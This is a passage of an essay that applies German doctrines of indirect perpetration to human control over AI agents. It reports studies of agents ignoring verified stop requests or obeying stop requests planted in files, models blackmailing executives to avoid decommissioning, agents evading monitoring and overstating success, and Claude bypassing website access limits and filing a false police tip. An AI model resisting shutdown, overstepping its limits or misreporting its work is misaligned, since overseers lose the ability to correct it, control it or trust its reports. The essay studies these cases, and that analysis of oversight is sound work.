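Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested whether AI agents obey stop requests by inserting the requests into recordings of agents at work. The recordings covered 50 tasks from each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 real sessions between developers and coding agents. They inserted six different requests, such as a plain order to stop or a notice that the requesting team had cancelled the task, at each of ten sampled points in every recording. They then observed how seven models responded, for a total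 of 63,000 trials. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator.

The models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer sessions. In a smaller set of runs, the researchers removed the signature check, so that the request arrived as plain text from an unknown source. They also hid stop requests in files and query results that the agents read during their work, where the correct response was to continue. The results on Terminal-Bench differ widely between models:

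| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without check | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

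Without the check, it is unclear whether a model ignores a request to stop because it resists being stopped or because anyone could have written the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine request, but it also stopped for most of the planted ones. Anyone who can write to such an agent's files can therefore usually decide whether it continues.

The signature check removes most of this ambiguity, but some models carried on after it confirmed the order to stop. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the failures came after a successful check. Almost a fifth of the failures in these sessions look harmless, because the model agreed to stop but selected the option for postponing. In other cases, the model put the task first. When one request warned that the token budget was nearly used up and ordered an immediate stop, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

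Criminal lawyers look back at a single act. If B gave in, A had control over the broken window, even if B might have been brave enough to refuse. Likewise, an overseer had control on the occasions when the agent yielded, even if the agent fails to yield a few per cent of the time. But a company has to choose its agent in advance, so the failure rate matters a great deal. The company also needs to know whether an agent stays stopped. Biyani and colleagues did not test this, because they recorded the response to one request and blocked the agents' commands. An agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would also have passed their trials.

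It is not clear how well such tests predict behaviour in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and giving it a false purpose worsened them.

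By contrast, the model in an earlier Anthropic study, from 2025, misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real than when it stated that it was in a test. According to Perez, leading models facing decommissioning in that study's simulated company blackmailed the executive responsible in 79% to 96% of runs. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on those scenarios.

The problem also occurs outside tests. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitoring and of overstating success, each in around 2% of sessions.

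Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, concerns limits more than stop commands. Claude took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. It submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and worked around access restrictions. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. According to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026), Claude sent a false tip through a police website, but a spam filter caught it before it reached detectives. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these cases much less severe than the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

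A restriction is in effect a stop command given in advance. It avoids the two-second problem because nobody has to press anything, but it still works only if the agent obeys. In these cases Claude was working on a task set by a human but did not keep to the limits, so the humans controlled its goal but not how it pursued it. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This replaces the limits with a barrier that works without Claude's cooperation.

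### Coercion and training

B still does not want to smash the window, but A's threat outweighs that wish. Training an AI model, if it succeeds, leaves no contrary aim for anyone to overcome. In the kind of training that matters most here, developers let the model attempt many tasks, score its attempts, and adjust the numbers inside it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers call the score a "reward", but the model does not weigh it against other wishes as a person might weigh a payment.

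German lawyers would normally find less control in shaping a person's character than in threatening them, though training could seem stronger than coercion. A has to keep the gun on B, who may run as soon as A looks away, while a trained disposition persists when nobody is watching and affects thousands of acts. But someone who brings up a child to admire thieves is not the perpetrator of the thefts that the child commits as an adult, because the adult acts on their own will, wherever it came from. The adult would be an instrument only if the upbringing left them unable to understand the wrong or to act on that understanding, and the reason would then be the incapacity.

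Training is better understood as a different kind of control from coercion. Coercion is directed at one act, such as breaking a particular window now, while training affects how an agent tends to respond in situations nobody has listed. A developer who trains an agent to bargain hard does not decide that it will buy valves from a certain supplier on Tuesday, and usually never hears about the purchase. Without knowing about the purchase, the developer cannot have control through another.

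The exception is a developer who trains the agent to perform a specific act. If the developer secretly trains the purchasing agent to prefer a relative's firm whenever that firm makes an offer, the developer settles the choice of supplier in advance, much as the programmer of the payroll script settled which records would disappear. The overseer did not make that choice, even if she set the goal and the price limit and had a working stop button.

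Training gives developers control over a model's dispositions only as far as they know what they are producing and can correct it. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced the blackmail in its tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Neither the people who wrote those texts nor the developers who overlooked their effect decided that a model would blackmail anyone. Anthropic says newer models no longer behave this way. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes another Anthropic experiment, in which a model trained in real coding environments began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or instructed it to do so.

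The overseer's button can send a stop command, but whether the agent obeys depends on how the developer trained it and on the software around it. Fable 5 obeyed every genuine request on Terminal-Bench when it could check the signature, and ignored nearly a quarter when it could not. An overseer could therefore lose much of her control over whether the agent acts if somebody else left out the signature check, even if her button and instructions stayed the same.

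## Knowledge-domination: who understands what is being done

Even a perfectly obedient agent will pay a fraudster if its overseer does not notice that the invoice is false. She can stop or correct the agent only if she knows that something is wrong. German lawyers discuss the link between knowledge and control mainly in cases of knowledge-domination.

In Koch's definition of this form of control, the person behind knows more about the situation than the person who acts, and deliberately uses the other's mistake or lack of information to commit the offence. The comparison covers only what these two people know about this act. The nurse may know far more than the doctor about giving injections, but only the doctor knows what is in the syringe.

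### Mistakes about the facts, the seriousness and the victim

In the simplest cases, such as the nurse's, the person in front does not know a fact that makes the act an offence. In another of Koch's cases, A encourages B to touch a high-voltage line and assures him that the current is off. B does not realize that he is harming himself, so he becomes the instrument of his own death. A single missing fact is enough in both cases, however much else the nurse or B knows.

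Other mistakes leave the person in front guilty of the crime. Under the responsibility principle, the person behind should then be at most an instigator or helper, but many scholars make exceptions. The dispute is still active, and Gründel (2026), in *Die mittelbare Täterschaft als Zurechnungsbegrenzung*, discusses seven kinds of mistake that do not reduce the responsibility of the person in front.

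Some of these mistakes concern how serious the act is. Suppose A knows that a painting belonging to C is a Kandinsky, but tells B, who knows nothing about art, that it is a worthless daub and persuades him to destroy it. B knows he is destroying somebody else's property, so he is guilty of criminal damage, but only A knows how great the damage is. Hefendehl's *Täterschaftliche Tatbegehung (Teil 3)* gives a similar example, in which V slips something into O's drink and expects it to cause a few hours of stomach ache, while H, who talked him into it, knows that O will end up in hospital.

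Those who regard A and H as perpetrators argue that the person in front is responsible for only a small part of the harm and might have refused if they had known about the rest. Their opponents answer that this makes the distinction between perpetrators and participants less clear without practical benefit, since an instigator faces the same penalty. Koch adds that nobody has found a workable test for how large the hidden harm must be. Roxin accepts control in these cases. According to Koch, most scholars did too in 2008, but Hefendehl, lecturing fifteen years later, describes this as the minority view.

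The Dohna case, named after the jurist Alexander Graf zu Dohna, concerns the victim's identity. K lies in ambush to kill A. A finds out and sends his own enemy, F, to the spot on a pretext. In the dusk K mistakes F for A and shoots him. K is guilty of an intentional killing, because he meant to kill the person he was aiming at and the law protects everyone's life equally.

Jurists disagree about A's liability. Roxin and others treat A as a perpetrator because sending a different victim turned the killing into a different act, which only A understood. Koch thinks A had no control, since K alone decided to kill and A's trick gave him no power over K. Koch would convict A only as a helper, because K had already decided to kill and so A cannot have instigated the killing. Hefendehl records the objection that even this is doubtful, because A did nothing to further K's plan. If so, there would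 be a serious gap in liability.

The wish to avoid that gap is a reason for punishing A, but not evidence that he had control. K decided to shoot somebody, and A decided whom. B decided to destroy a painting, but only A knew that it was a masterpiece. One person can therefore control an act under one description while somebody else controls it under another, and a yes-or-no question about control does not capture this.

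### The Cat King

Some people know what they are doing but wrongly believe that the law allows it. Under § 17 of the Criminal Code, they act without guilt if they could not have avoided the mistake. Otherwise they are guilty, but the court may reduce the sentence.

In Koch's example of an unavoidable mistake, a criminal law professor cannot mark exam papers because a neighbour's child is too noisy. He tells the child's father that parents still have a legal right to beat their children as punishment, knowing this is false. The father may rely on such an expert, so he acts without guilt when he beats the child, and the professor commits bodily harm through him.

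In 1988 the Federal Court of Justice had to decide how to treat a mistake that was avoidable. *Anmerkung zu BGHSt. 35, 347 („Katzenkönig-Fall“)* (Kretschmer, 2020) reproduces the facts from the judgment.

R, an easily influenced police officer, lived with P and with H, a woman he loved. H and P first convinced him that pimps and gangsters were threatening H, which pushed him into the role of her protector. They then used acting tricks, mystical rituals and feigned powers of hypnosis and clairvoyance to make him believe in the "Cat King", a being that had supposedly embodied evil for thousands of years and threatened the world. R came to think he had been chosen to fight it alongside them. He had to pass tests of courage, be baptized as a Catholic and swear eternal loyalty to H. At this stage they were using him for their own amusement.

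In mid-1986, H learned that a former boyfriend had married. She decided, out of hatred and jealousy, to have R kill the man's wife, and P, who wanted to be rid of a rival, tacitly agreed. H told R that the Cat King demanded the woman as a human sacrifice because of the many mistakes R had made. She said that if he did not kill her soon, the Cat King would destroy humanity, or at least millions of people. R recognized that this would be murder and appealed to the commandment against killing. H and P replied that the commandment did not apply to them because they had a divine mission to save humanity.

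R's conscience troubled him, but he weighed one life against millions. Late on 30 July 1986 he went to the woman's flower shop, pretended he wanted to buy roses, and stabbed her from behind with a knife P had given him. When other people came to help her, he fled, expecting her to die, but she survived. The trial court sentenced H and P to life imprisonment for attempted murder. It sentenced R to nine years and ordered his confinement in a psychiatric hospital.

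The Federal Court began with R. He believed in a danger that did not exist, but necessity under § 34 never permits weighing one life against others. The killing would therefore have been unlawful even if the Cat King had been real, so R's mistake was about the law. The judges also held that he could have avoided the mistake. As Hefendehl explains, they expected a police officer, even one with R's delusions, to search his conscience and ask somebody he trusted.

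R was therefore guilty, and under a strict responsibility principle H and P could only have been instigators. A teaching worksheet from the Universität Tübingen (2025) still lists several well-known supporters of this principle, including Günther Jakobs and Rolf Dietrich Herzberg.

The court disagreed. Everyone accepts that a person can commit an offence through someone whose mistake of law is unavoidable, as the professor did. The judges pointed out that someone who makes an avoidable mistake also fails to see, at the time, that the act is wrong. The fact that he could have known better need not reduce the control of whoever misled him. To distinguish perpetrators from instigators, the judges looked instead at the kind of mistake, how far it reached, and how intensely the people behind the act had influenced the person who carried it out. H and P had created R's delusion, knowingly used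 it to plan the attack, and exploited a close relationship that he could hardly escape. The court held that they had committed the attempted killing through R, although he was also guilty as a perpetrator.

Koch agrees, because H and P could steer R as they liked. Kretschmer notes that the court's case-by-case approach gives judges much freedom, whereas the strict principle offers legal certainty. He also thinks the court should have ignored the superstition, because secular law should not give weight to magical beliefs, whether they help or harm a defendant. If the Cat King had demanded the destruction of a painting, R's imagined emergency would have justified the damage, and by the court's logic he would have gone unpunished.

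### Mistakes about the reason for acting

A mistake that concerns only the motive normally gives the person behind the act no control over it. In Hefendehl's example, H falsely tells V that O is having an affair with V's wife, and V beats O up. V understands everything about the beating that matters legally and decides on it himself, so H is an instigator.

Koch compares two cases of suicide to show the limit of knowledge-domination. In the Sirius case, decided in 1983, a man persuaded a woman that he came from Sirius and that she would live on in a new body if she gave up her old one. She tried to kill herself but survived. The court convicted him of attempted murder through her because she had not understood that she was ending her life. In the second case, a doctor tells a healthy man that he is dying of cancer and foresees that he will kill himself, which he does. The man knows what he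 is doing and is mistaken only about his reason for doing it. Koch therefore denies that the doctor has control, though other scholars would treat him as a perpetrator because the deceived man did not choose freely.

### A knowledge test for overseers

In these cases the person in front knows too little, but with an AI agent the person behind is usually the one who knows too little. The purchasing agent has processed the offers, the messages and the delivery note, while its overseer may have seen only a few lines about them. To apply the German criteria to the overseer, we have to reason from what those criteria require of the person behind.

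Like the colleague who unknowingly passes on the poisoned syringe, an overseer who approves a payment without knowing that the delivery note is forged does not control the payment of a forged claim. The first requirement of a knowledge test for overseers is therefore that *the human must know the facts that determine what the act is*.

The second part is that *she must know them at least as well as the agent does*. Suppose the agent's records show that the receiving account does not belong to the supplier, but nobody has told the overseer. If she releases the money, she is like the nurse, because she takes the final step without knowing a fact that would have changed her decision. This is true even if nobody deceived her, although an AI that deliberately withholds information from people raises further problems. A fact counts as known to the agent if it is in the agent's records and can affect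 what the agent does.

This standard is lower than Koch's, which requires the person behind to know more than the person in front. The nurse's decision counts as the doctor's because the doctor knows more. Equal knowledge is not enough, since a human buyer who knew everything the overseer knew would be fully responsible. An overseer who passes the test therefore does not have control unless she also has power over the act, for example because no payment leaves the account without her approval.

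The test depends on which facts count as decisive. In criminal law, statutes largely settle this. The law on homicide, for example, protects every human being, so it makes no difference to K's guilt that he shot the wrong man. A company has no statute that defines its purchases, and the payee's identity may matter most. The company would have to write down which facts make a purchase the one it wanted, such as the goods, the quantity, the price, the payee, and any legal obstacle.

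Koch's objection that nobody can say how large a hidden harm must be also applies here. A company can answer it by setting a threshold, for instance by treating any price more than 5% above the usual one as a different purchase. The threshold would be arbitrary, but everybody would know it in advance.

A further choice is whether the overseer must actually know these facts or only be able to find them out. The Cat King judgment supports requiring actual knowledge, since the court did not treat what R could have known as decisive. An overseer who never opened the delivery note did not understand the payment, even if they could have opened it. The strict responsibility principle supports requiring only the ability to find out, because a person whose ignorance was avoidable remains responsible for their decision.

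Actual knowledge is the better standard for defining control, because the definition is meant to describe who determines what happens. An awkward result is that an overseer can lose control simply by not looking. She may still be to blame, but that depends on whether she had a duty to look.

The overseer's opportunity to check still matters when a company designs her job. Koch discusses a witness who lies in court to get his enemy imprisoned. Most scholars hold that the witness deprives the enemy of his liberty through the judges. Koch disagrees, because judges must investigate the truth themselves and weigh the evidence freely, so the witness influences their decision but does not dominate it. But he accepts that someone can commit the offence by deceiving a police officer into making a provisional arrest, since the officer does not have to investigate all the facts first. An overseer with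 time and sources of her own resembles Koch's judges, while one who has only the agent's summary is closer to the police officer.

### Whether she must understand how the agent works

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand them and intervene. Trincado Castán (2025), in *El sesgo de automatización en la supervisión humana*, divides the abilities listed in Article 14(4) into two groups. The first includes understanding the system's capacities and limits, remaining aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a system's output too readily), and interpreting the output correctly. The second includes disregarding or reversing an output and interrupting the system. Trincado Castán criticizes phrases such as "adequately understand" as vague and notes that the Act does not explain how overseers should do their work.

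The German cases suggest that the overseer does not need to understand the system's inner workings. The doctor does not have to know how the poison stops the heart, as long as he knows that the injection will kill. H did not need a psychological theory of R's delusion, only to know how he would react to her commands. Both understood the likely effect of their actions in the situation.

A general understanding of the system may also not be enough. An expert on language models who has not seen the delivery note does not know whether the company is about to pay for stolen valves, but a buyer with no technical training may find out by calling the manufacturer and checking the serial numbers.

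An objection is that past results can be a poor guide to a learning system's effects. Gleß and Weigend's driverless car may pass every test and then miss right-of-way signs in a certain light. If a developer has secretly trained the purchasing agent to favour a relative's firm, each purchase may look normal on its own. To detect this, somebody would have to compare many purchases or examine how the developer trained the model.

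This objection shows that knowledge of how a system works internally can be good evidence about its likely effects, but not that such knowledge is a separate condition of control. The evidence is also more useful to whoever decides whether the company may use the agent at all than to the person who approves the next payment. She mainly needs to know the conditions under which the agent tends to go wrong and whether they apply to this purchase.

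### Automation bias

An overseer may fail to take in the decisive facts even when they are all on her screen. Trincado Castán reports that people rely on automated systems even when other sources of information are available, and sometimes act against their own judgement and experience. He gives several causes. People save mental effort when they make decisions. When they share a task with a machine, they tend to become less careful, as they do in human teams, and to leave part of the responsibility to it. They often assume that a computer is more capable than they are.

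The resulting errors can be omissions or positive acts. The overseer of the purchasing agent might fail to stop a payment because the agent raised no warning, or she might approve a supplier she would have rejected if she had read the offers herself.

According to Trincado Castán, some studies suggest that people can make more errors with an automated aid than without one because they become less vigilant, whether or not they understand the aid's limits or say they do. He relies on work that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. That work concerns much older technology, so we cannot use it to estimate how many faulty purchases someone overlooks when she supervises a current AI agent. But if the finding holds for such agents, a training course on their weaknesses will not be enough to keep overseers attentive.

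The finding also weakens one of the AI Act's safeguards. Trincado Castán argues that an overseer who could have known about automation bias in general was not necessarily negligent. A court would still have to ask whether she could have foreseen the particular failure and prevented the harm. He warns against making scapegoats of overseers merely because they are closest to the risk, since they often have no real chance to control it.

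An evaluator who wants to establish what an overseer knows therefore needs to do more than list the documents available to her. One practical method would be to mix purchases with known faults into her queue, with the payments blocked, and count how many she catches. The evaluator should count each kind of fault separately, since the overseer might reliably spot inflated prices but miss most of the wrong payees. The evaluator should also count how many sound purchases she rejects, because an overseer who refuses everything would catch every fault.

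### Four hundred approvals in a shift

Suppose the purchasing agent now needs the overseer's approval for every payment. In an eight-hour shift it sends her 400 requests, which leaves 72 seconds for each if she never takes a break. For one of them she sees only the supplier's name and a summary written by the agent: 40 valves for €9,200, the cheapest of three offers, with delivery by Friday.

Trincado Castán describes two situations in which effective human oversight is impossible. In one, a careful person would need more time than is available. In the other, the overseer has little information, or only what the system provides. Both apply to this overseer, although her arrangement counts as "human in the loop", the usual name for systems that cannot act until a person confirms.

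The facts she lacks correspond to the kinds of mistake in the criminal cases:

| Kind of mistake | What she does not know | Where she could check |
|---|---|---|
| What the act is | Whether the valves exist, fit the company's machines and belong to the seller | Technical data, serial numbers, proof of ownership |
| Seriousness | Whether the price is normal, and whether the agent has already ordered the same valves | Earlier invoices, open orders |
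| Identity | Who owns the account that will receive the money | The bank, the company's supplier register |
| Lawfulness | Whether sanctions or export rules prohibit the deal | Official lists, the legal department |
| Motive | Whether the two other offers were genuine | The original offers, the agent's messages |

Under the German doctrine, the last row would normally not matter. If she approves the valves because she wrongly believes that two other suppliers were more expensive, she still knows that she is buying 40 valves for €9,200. But if the company's rules allow a purchase only after three genuine offers, whether this purchase is permitted depends partly on those offers. The company would have to include them in its list of decisive facts.

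An overseer who sees only the summary controls whether €9,200 leaves the account, provided that the figure matches the payment order. She does not control whether the money goes to a fraudster or pays for stolen goods, because she lacks the information to tell such a payment from a legitimate one. She fails both parts of the knowledge test if the agent's records contain the warning signs, and only the first part if they do not.

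Access to the original documents would help her only if she had time to read them. If a proper check took six minutes, she could check 80 of the 400 requests in a shift and would have to approve or reject the other 320 without checking them. Purchases may be quite different from Zhang's coding sessions, but if the agent severely overstated its success at the same rate of around 2%, she would receive eight misleading summaries per shift. If she picked her 80 requests at random, she would check fewer than two of those eight on average, and in about one shift in six she would check none of them.

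The company could still use random checks to find out how often the agent's summaries are wrong. But the checks would give the overseer no knowledge of the purchases she did not open, and so no control over them.

The company could instead reduce the number of requests the overseer has to review. Suppose 360 of them are repeat orders from suppliers whose goods, prices and account numbers she has already checked and fixed. Ordinary software could compare each payment with those terms and block any that differed. She would control those terms by steering beforehand, though she would still not know if one of the suppliers had begun to sell stolen goods. She would have twelve minutes for each of the other 40 requests, which is enough for two of the six-minute checks if she spends the time on the original documents and not on a longer summary from the agent.

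## Organizational control: commanding many replaceable agents

A company may run hundreds of copies of its purchasing agent, and then no overseer can learn the facts of every purchase. German criminal lawyers developed the doctrine of organizational control to address a similar problem in dictatorships, where leaders gave general orders and often knew neither the killers nor the victims.

### The desk perpetrator

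Roxin proposed the idea in a 1963 essay, soon after a court in Jerusalem tried Adolf Eichmann for his leading part in the murder of the Jews. Germans call people like Eichmann *Schreibtischtäter*, or "desk perpetrators". In *El dominio de organización como forma independiente de autoría mediata*, a lecture given in Seville in 2006, Roxin recalled that he had wanted to give this everyday word a precise legal meaning.

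The responsibility principle was the obstacle. A camp guard who murdered prisoners knew what he was doing, and courts could convict him as fully responsible. On a strict reading of the principle, the decision to kill was therefore his, and the official who sent the order was at most an instigator.

Lawyers had tried other solutions since the war, as Czisnik (2021) recounts in *Claus Roxins Aufsatz „Straftaten im Rahmen organisatorischer Machtapparate“ aus dem Jahr 1963*. In 1946 the legal philosopher Gustav Radbruch wrote in passing that anyone who abuses a right of command over people bound to obey is an indirect perpetrator, but did not work out the conditions. At Nuremberg, the American prosecutor wanted the judges to declare whole organizations criminal so that later courts could convict their members. The judges refused to declare Hitler's cabinet criminal because it had not acted as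 a group since 1937. Czisnik sees the lack of cabinet meetings as a sign of a system built on blind obedience to a leader, which a theory of people acting together could not capture.

Some German scholars still treat the leader and the killer as joint perpetrators. Roxin objects that they don't make a joint decision when one gives an order and the other obeys it, and that the leader usually does not know the killer and does nothing at the scene. Others treat the leader as an instigator. Roxin replies that an instigator lets someone else decide whether and how the crime happens. In a criminal apparatus, the leader makes that decision, while the killer is often there by chance and could rarely save the victim by refusing.

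Roxin treats the whole apparatus as the leader's instrument. The killer has action control because he commits the act with his own hands, and the leader has organizational control because the apparatus will produce the result whoever is on duty. Both can therefore be perpetrators of the same killing. Roxin also argues that control through others can rest on the leader's own position, rather than on a defect in the person who commits the act, if that position makes the result more certain than a threat or a lie would.

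If he is right, organizational control avoids a difficulty that the other forms of indirect perpetration face when applied to AI agents. An agent may have no will to overcome and no beliefs to falsify, but organizational control requires neither.

Yıldız (2025) disagrees with Roxin. He argues that dominating someone's will requires exploiting a defect in it, and that a theory without this requirement is a practical solution that lacks a firm philosophical basis. Yet he accepts that the head of a strict hierarchy commits a graver wrong than an ordinary instigator, and he would justify calling the leader an indirect perpetrator by appealing to special duties owed to the victim. His criticism challenges the word "domination" more than the claim that the leader determines whether the killing happens, and a definition of control depends mainly on that claim.

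### Roxin's four conditions

By 2006 Roxin required four things for organizational control:

- **Power of command:** The person behind has authority to give orders in a tightly run organization and uses it to bring about the offence.
- **Detachment from the law:** The organization operates outside the law as far as these offences are concerned, even if it otherwise obeys the law.
- **Replaceable executors:** Many people are available to carry out the order, so one person's refusal or failure does not prevent the result.
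- **Heightened readiness to act:** Membership makes people more willing to carry out such orders than they would be on their own, without excusing them.

A person can have power of command while taking orders from above. In Roxin's example, a concentration camp commandant was an indirect perpetrator of the murders he ordered, even if his superiors had told him to order them. A chain of command can therefore contain several indirect perpetrators. Camp staff who neither ordered killings nor took part in them can only be helpers.

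Detachment from the law is controversial even among Roxin's supporters. He defends it with a thought experiment about the Berlin Wall. If East Germany had generally prohibited the killing of fugitives, and a few officials had ordered it without authority, a border guard could have refused at any time by appealing to the law. The officials could not have relied on the killing being carried out, so they would have been instigators.

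Roxin added the last condition after deciding that the other three were not enough. He lists different reasons why members may be ready to carry out an order. Some adapt to what the group expects. Others are ambitious, fanatical or cruel, and believe that they will go unpunished. Some oppose the act but tell themselves that somebody else would do it anyway, or fear losing their job or the respect of colleagues. Roxin concedes that none of these influences gives the leader control over any individual member, since each remains free to refuse. But together, these influences make the organization more likely to carry out the order.

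### From Buenos Aires to the Berlin Wall

According to Roxin, the conviction of the Argentine junta in the 1980s already relied on organizational control. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) adopted it in 1994, in a case against three members of East Germany's National Defence Council. The case concerned seven people who died between 1971 and 1989 trying to flee across the border.

Border guards shot two of the seven fugitives, and mines killed the other five. Every order to lay mines or shoot derived from the defence minister's annual orders, which required a prior decision by the council. The orders were to prevent escapes by any means, and those responsible accepted that fugitives might die. Soldiers learned that a successful escape would have "consequences" for them. Superiors praised those who stopped a fugitive, even by killing him, and after the last of these deaths the marksmen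 were guests of honour at a dinner.

The trial court in Berlin found K. and S. guilty of instigation and A. of assistance. It held that the council members had no control over the act because the man with the gun ultimately decided whether and how to shoot. It said the same applied to the mines, since border officers could have switched them off when necessary.

On appeal, the BGH convicted all three as indirect perpetrators of intentional killing. The judges accepted that the responsibility principle normally applies, but made an exception where the person behind the offence uses organizational structures in which his contribution sets off regular processes and leads "almost automatically" to the offence. He must know this, exploit the unconditional readiness of those who act, and want the result as his own. The soldier still has to decide, but his decision is no obstacle because the organizational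 structure determines it in advance.

The judges found that the council members knew the troops would carry out the orders and had received reports about the dead. The members had not made every decision freely. At a ministry meeting in 1971, K. asked whether the mines could fire hard-rubber balls instead of fragments, and Erich Honecker, the council's chairman, decided against it. The BGH still held that the defendants' role was not entirely subordinate to his.

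The judgment is useful for thinking about machines for two reasons. Its test depends on how reliably the structure turns orders into results, so the court did not have to establish what an individual soldier believed. Most of the deaths also involved mines that fired without any further human decision. In Teichmann's terms, the mines would be tools of the soldiers who laid them, and only the soldiers would be the council's intermediaries.

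The pre-trial judges of the International Criminal Court used a similar test in 2008 in the case against Katanga and Ngudjolo. Its three elements were control over the organization, an organized and hierarchical apparatus of power, and "almost automatic compliance with the orders". It did not include detachment from the law. The judges combined this test with a theory of joint control because there were two alleged leaders. In November 2012 the trial judges gave notice that they might reclassify Katanga's role, and in 2014 they convicted him as an accessory instead.

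### What a refusal would change

Critics have mainly attacked replaceability. Roxin discusses an objection by Joachim Renzikowski, who accepts that a large supply of willing killers guarantees the result, but argues that what the others would have done gives the leader no control over the man who did act. Roxin answers that this objection considers only the leader and that man. He argues that the leader's instrument is the organization, and that the presence of other willing members is a fact about it, not a mere hypothesis.

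Each of them seems right about a different question in defining control. Whether the victim dies depends on what happens if somebody refuses, so the other members matter even if they never act. How the victim dies may still depend on the man who pulls the trigger. Replaceability therefore gives the leader control over *whether* the act happens, but the leader controls *how* it happens only as far as the orders and routines fix it.

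Another critic, Friedrich-Christian Schroeder, points to specialists whom nobody can replace. Roxin accepts that a secret service does not control a person through its organization if it has to recruit them because only they can commit a certain crime. Unless it coerces the specialist in a way that excuses them under § 35, the service is an instigator, as a private individual would be. The same is true of a criminal gang that orders forged passports from an independent workshop.

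Rolf Dietrich Herzberg raises the most difficult case for Roxin, a guard at the Wall who could have shot wide or looked away. Roxin replies that such a border system works only if the guards watch each other, and that an escape made possible by one guard's sabotage would have been a "breakdown" of the organization. He adds that breakdowns are rarer in such an apparatus than when someone commits a crime through a person who is deceived or not criminally responsible.

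This reply relies less on replaceability than it seems to. When a fugitive is already on the ladder, there may be no time for another guard to step in. The leaders could rely on the result because the surveillance, the threatened consequences and the praise influenced the guard who was already there. Roxin himself concludes from the comparison with the camps that executors can be replaceable to different degrees, and that control should not rest on replaceability alone.

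Replacement is much easier in purchasing. Suppose the company now runs 200 copies of its agent. A dispatching program gives each order to a free copy and, if that copy refuses or gets stuck, passes the order to another. The valves usually stay on sale long enough for another copy to try, so the purchase can still succeed after one copy fails.

### Ordinary companies

The BGH went further than the case required and wrote that the same approach could settle questions of responsibility in running businesses. A later BGH ruling repeated the formula with business structures included. Roxin rejects this extension and reports that most German scholars do too. He thinks companies generally lack at least three of his four conditions. They usually operate within the law, they cannot freely replace employees who are willing to commit crimes, and their staff have no heightened readiness to commit them,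 since they risk both punishment and dismissal. He would rather hold managers liable for breaching a duty to keep the company's conduct lawful.

Küpper, in *Der Täter hinter dem Täter*, would limit organizational control to abuse of state power. Orozco López (2018), in *Beteiligung an organisatorischen Machtapparaten*, criticizes the theory more generally, arguing that the BGH has no substantive basis for its formula and blurs the boundaries between nearly all forms of participation by applying the formula to very different cases. He also argues that Roxin's version cannot explain why the leader should be more responsible than the subordinates.

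On Roxin's view, then, the purchasing company's overseer would not have organizational control even over a human purchasing department. But Roxin requires the organization to be detached from the law because a subordinate who can appeal to the law may refuse to commit a crime, and the leader then can't rely on the result. This concern does not arise when the overseer orders ordinary valves from an honest supplier, since nobody has a legal reason to refuse.

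For lawful acts, the condition could therefore be that the agents follow no other rule that conflicts with the order. An AI agent may have learned such rules in training. If the developer has trained it to refuse to buy stolen goods, an overseer who orders it to buy some cannot rely on it to comply, however many copies of the agent she has. She may have organizational control over ordinary purchases without having it over this one.

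This adaptation goes beyond what Roxin or the BGH proposed, and it has the same drawback as treating mere obedience as control. Under it, a supermarket chain's managers would control the prices that thousands of cashiers charge, although each cashier is fully responsible. The definition would have to rely mainly on replaceability and readiness to stay narrow.

### Whether a fleet is an organization

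García Alfaraz considers whether the people behind an autonomous weapon could be indirect perpetrators through control of a "technological organization". She recognizes that Roxin's theory requires effective and foreseeable control, which is difficult when the weapon's behaviour is adaptive and opaque. She therefore applies the idea to the structure that makes the weapon possible and supervises it. The people in charge would answer for design, supervision and risk management rather than for each decision of the weapon. She calls this a change of paradigm because the purpose is to prevent risks, not to attribute a specific result.

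Teichmann takes the opposite view. He argues that a program's regularity is not an organizational structure in the case law's sense, and that treating it as one would leave an already disputed theory without content. He thinks a ransomware business might qualify if replaceable people carry out the attacks while the central group controls the infrastructure, the decryption keys and the payments. He is cautious even there, because people who merely buy and sell standard services, such as access to a botnet, often lack organizational ties.

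Teichmann's objection is convincing for fixed code, and not only because of the wording of the law. The point of the theory is that an apparatus can make a single soldier's refusal irrelevant. A thousand computers running the same payroll script carry out one decision a thousand times, and none of them could refuse, so an organization has no uncertainty to remove.

AI agents resemble the soldiers in one respect. They sometimes decline a task, abandon it or do something else, and a dispatching program can then pass the task to another copy. This makes the comparison useful for defining control, but it does not make the copies members of an organization under § 25.

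García Alfaraz's proposal has a different weakness for this purpose. Someone who designs and supervises a structure may control how much risk it creates without controlling any particular act. If a weapon hits a hospital because of a flaw its makers should have found, they may have failed in their duty, but they did not decide to hit the hospital. Her account is therefore more useful for working out what organizations should do than for identifying who controlled what happened.

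### Five people and five copies

The number of available executors matters only if they do not all refuse for the same reason. Suppose the dispatcher offers an order to up to five executors, one after another, and each refuses with probability 0.2. The order fails only if all five refuse. If they are people who decide independently, the probability of that is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032 (one order in 3,125).

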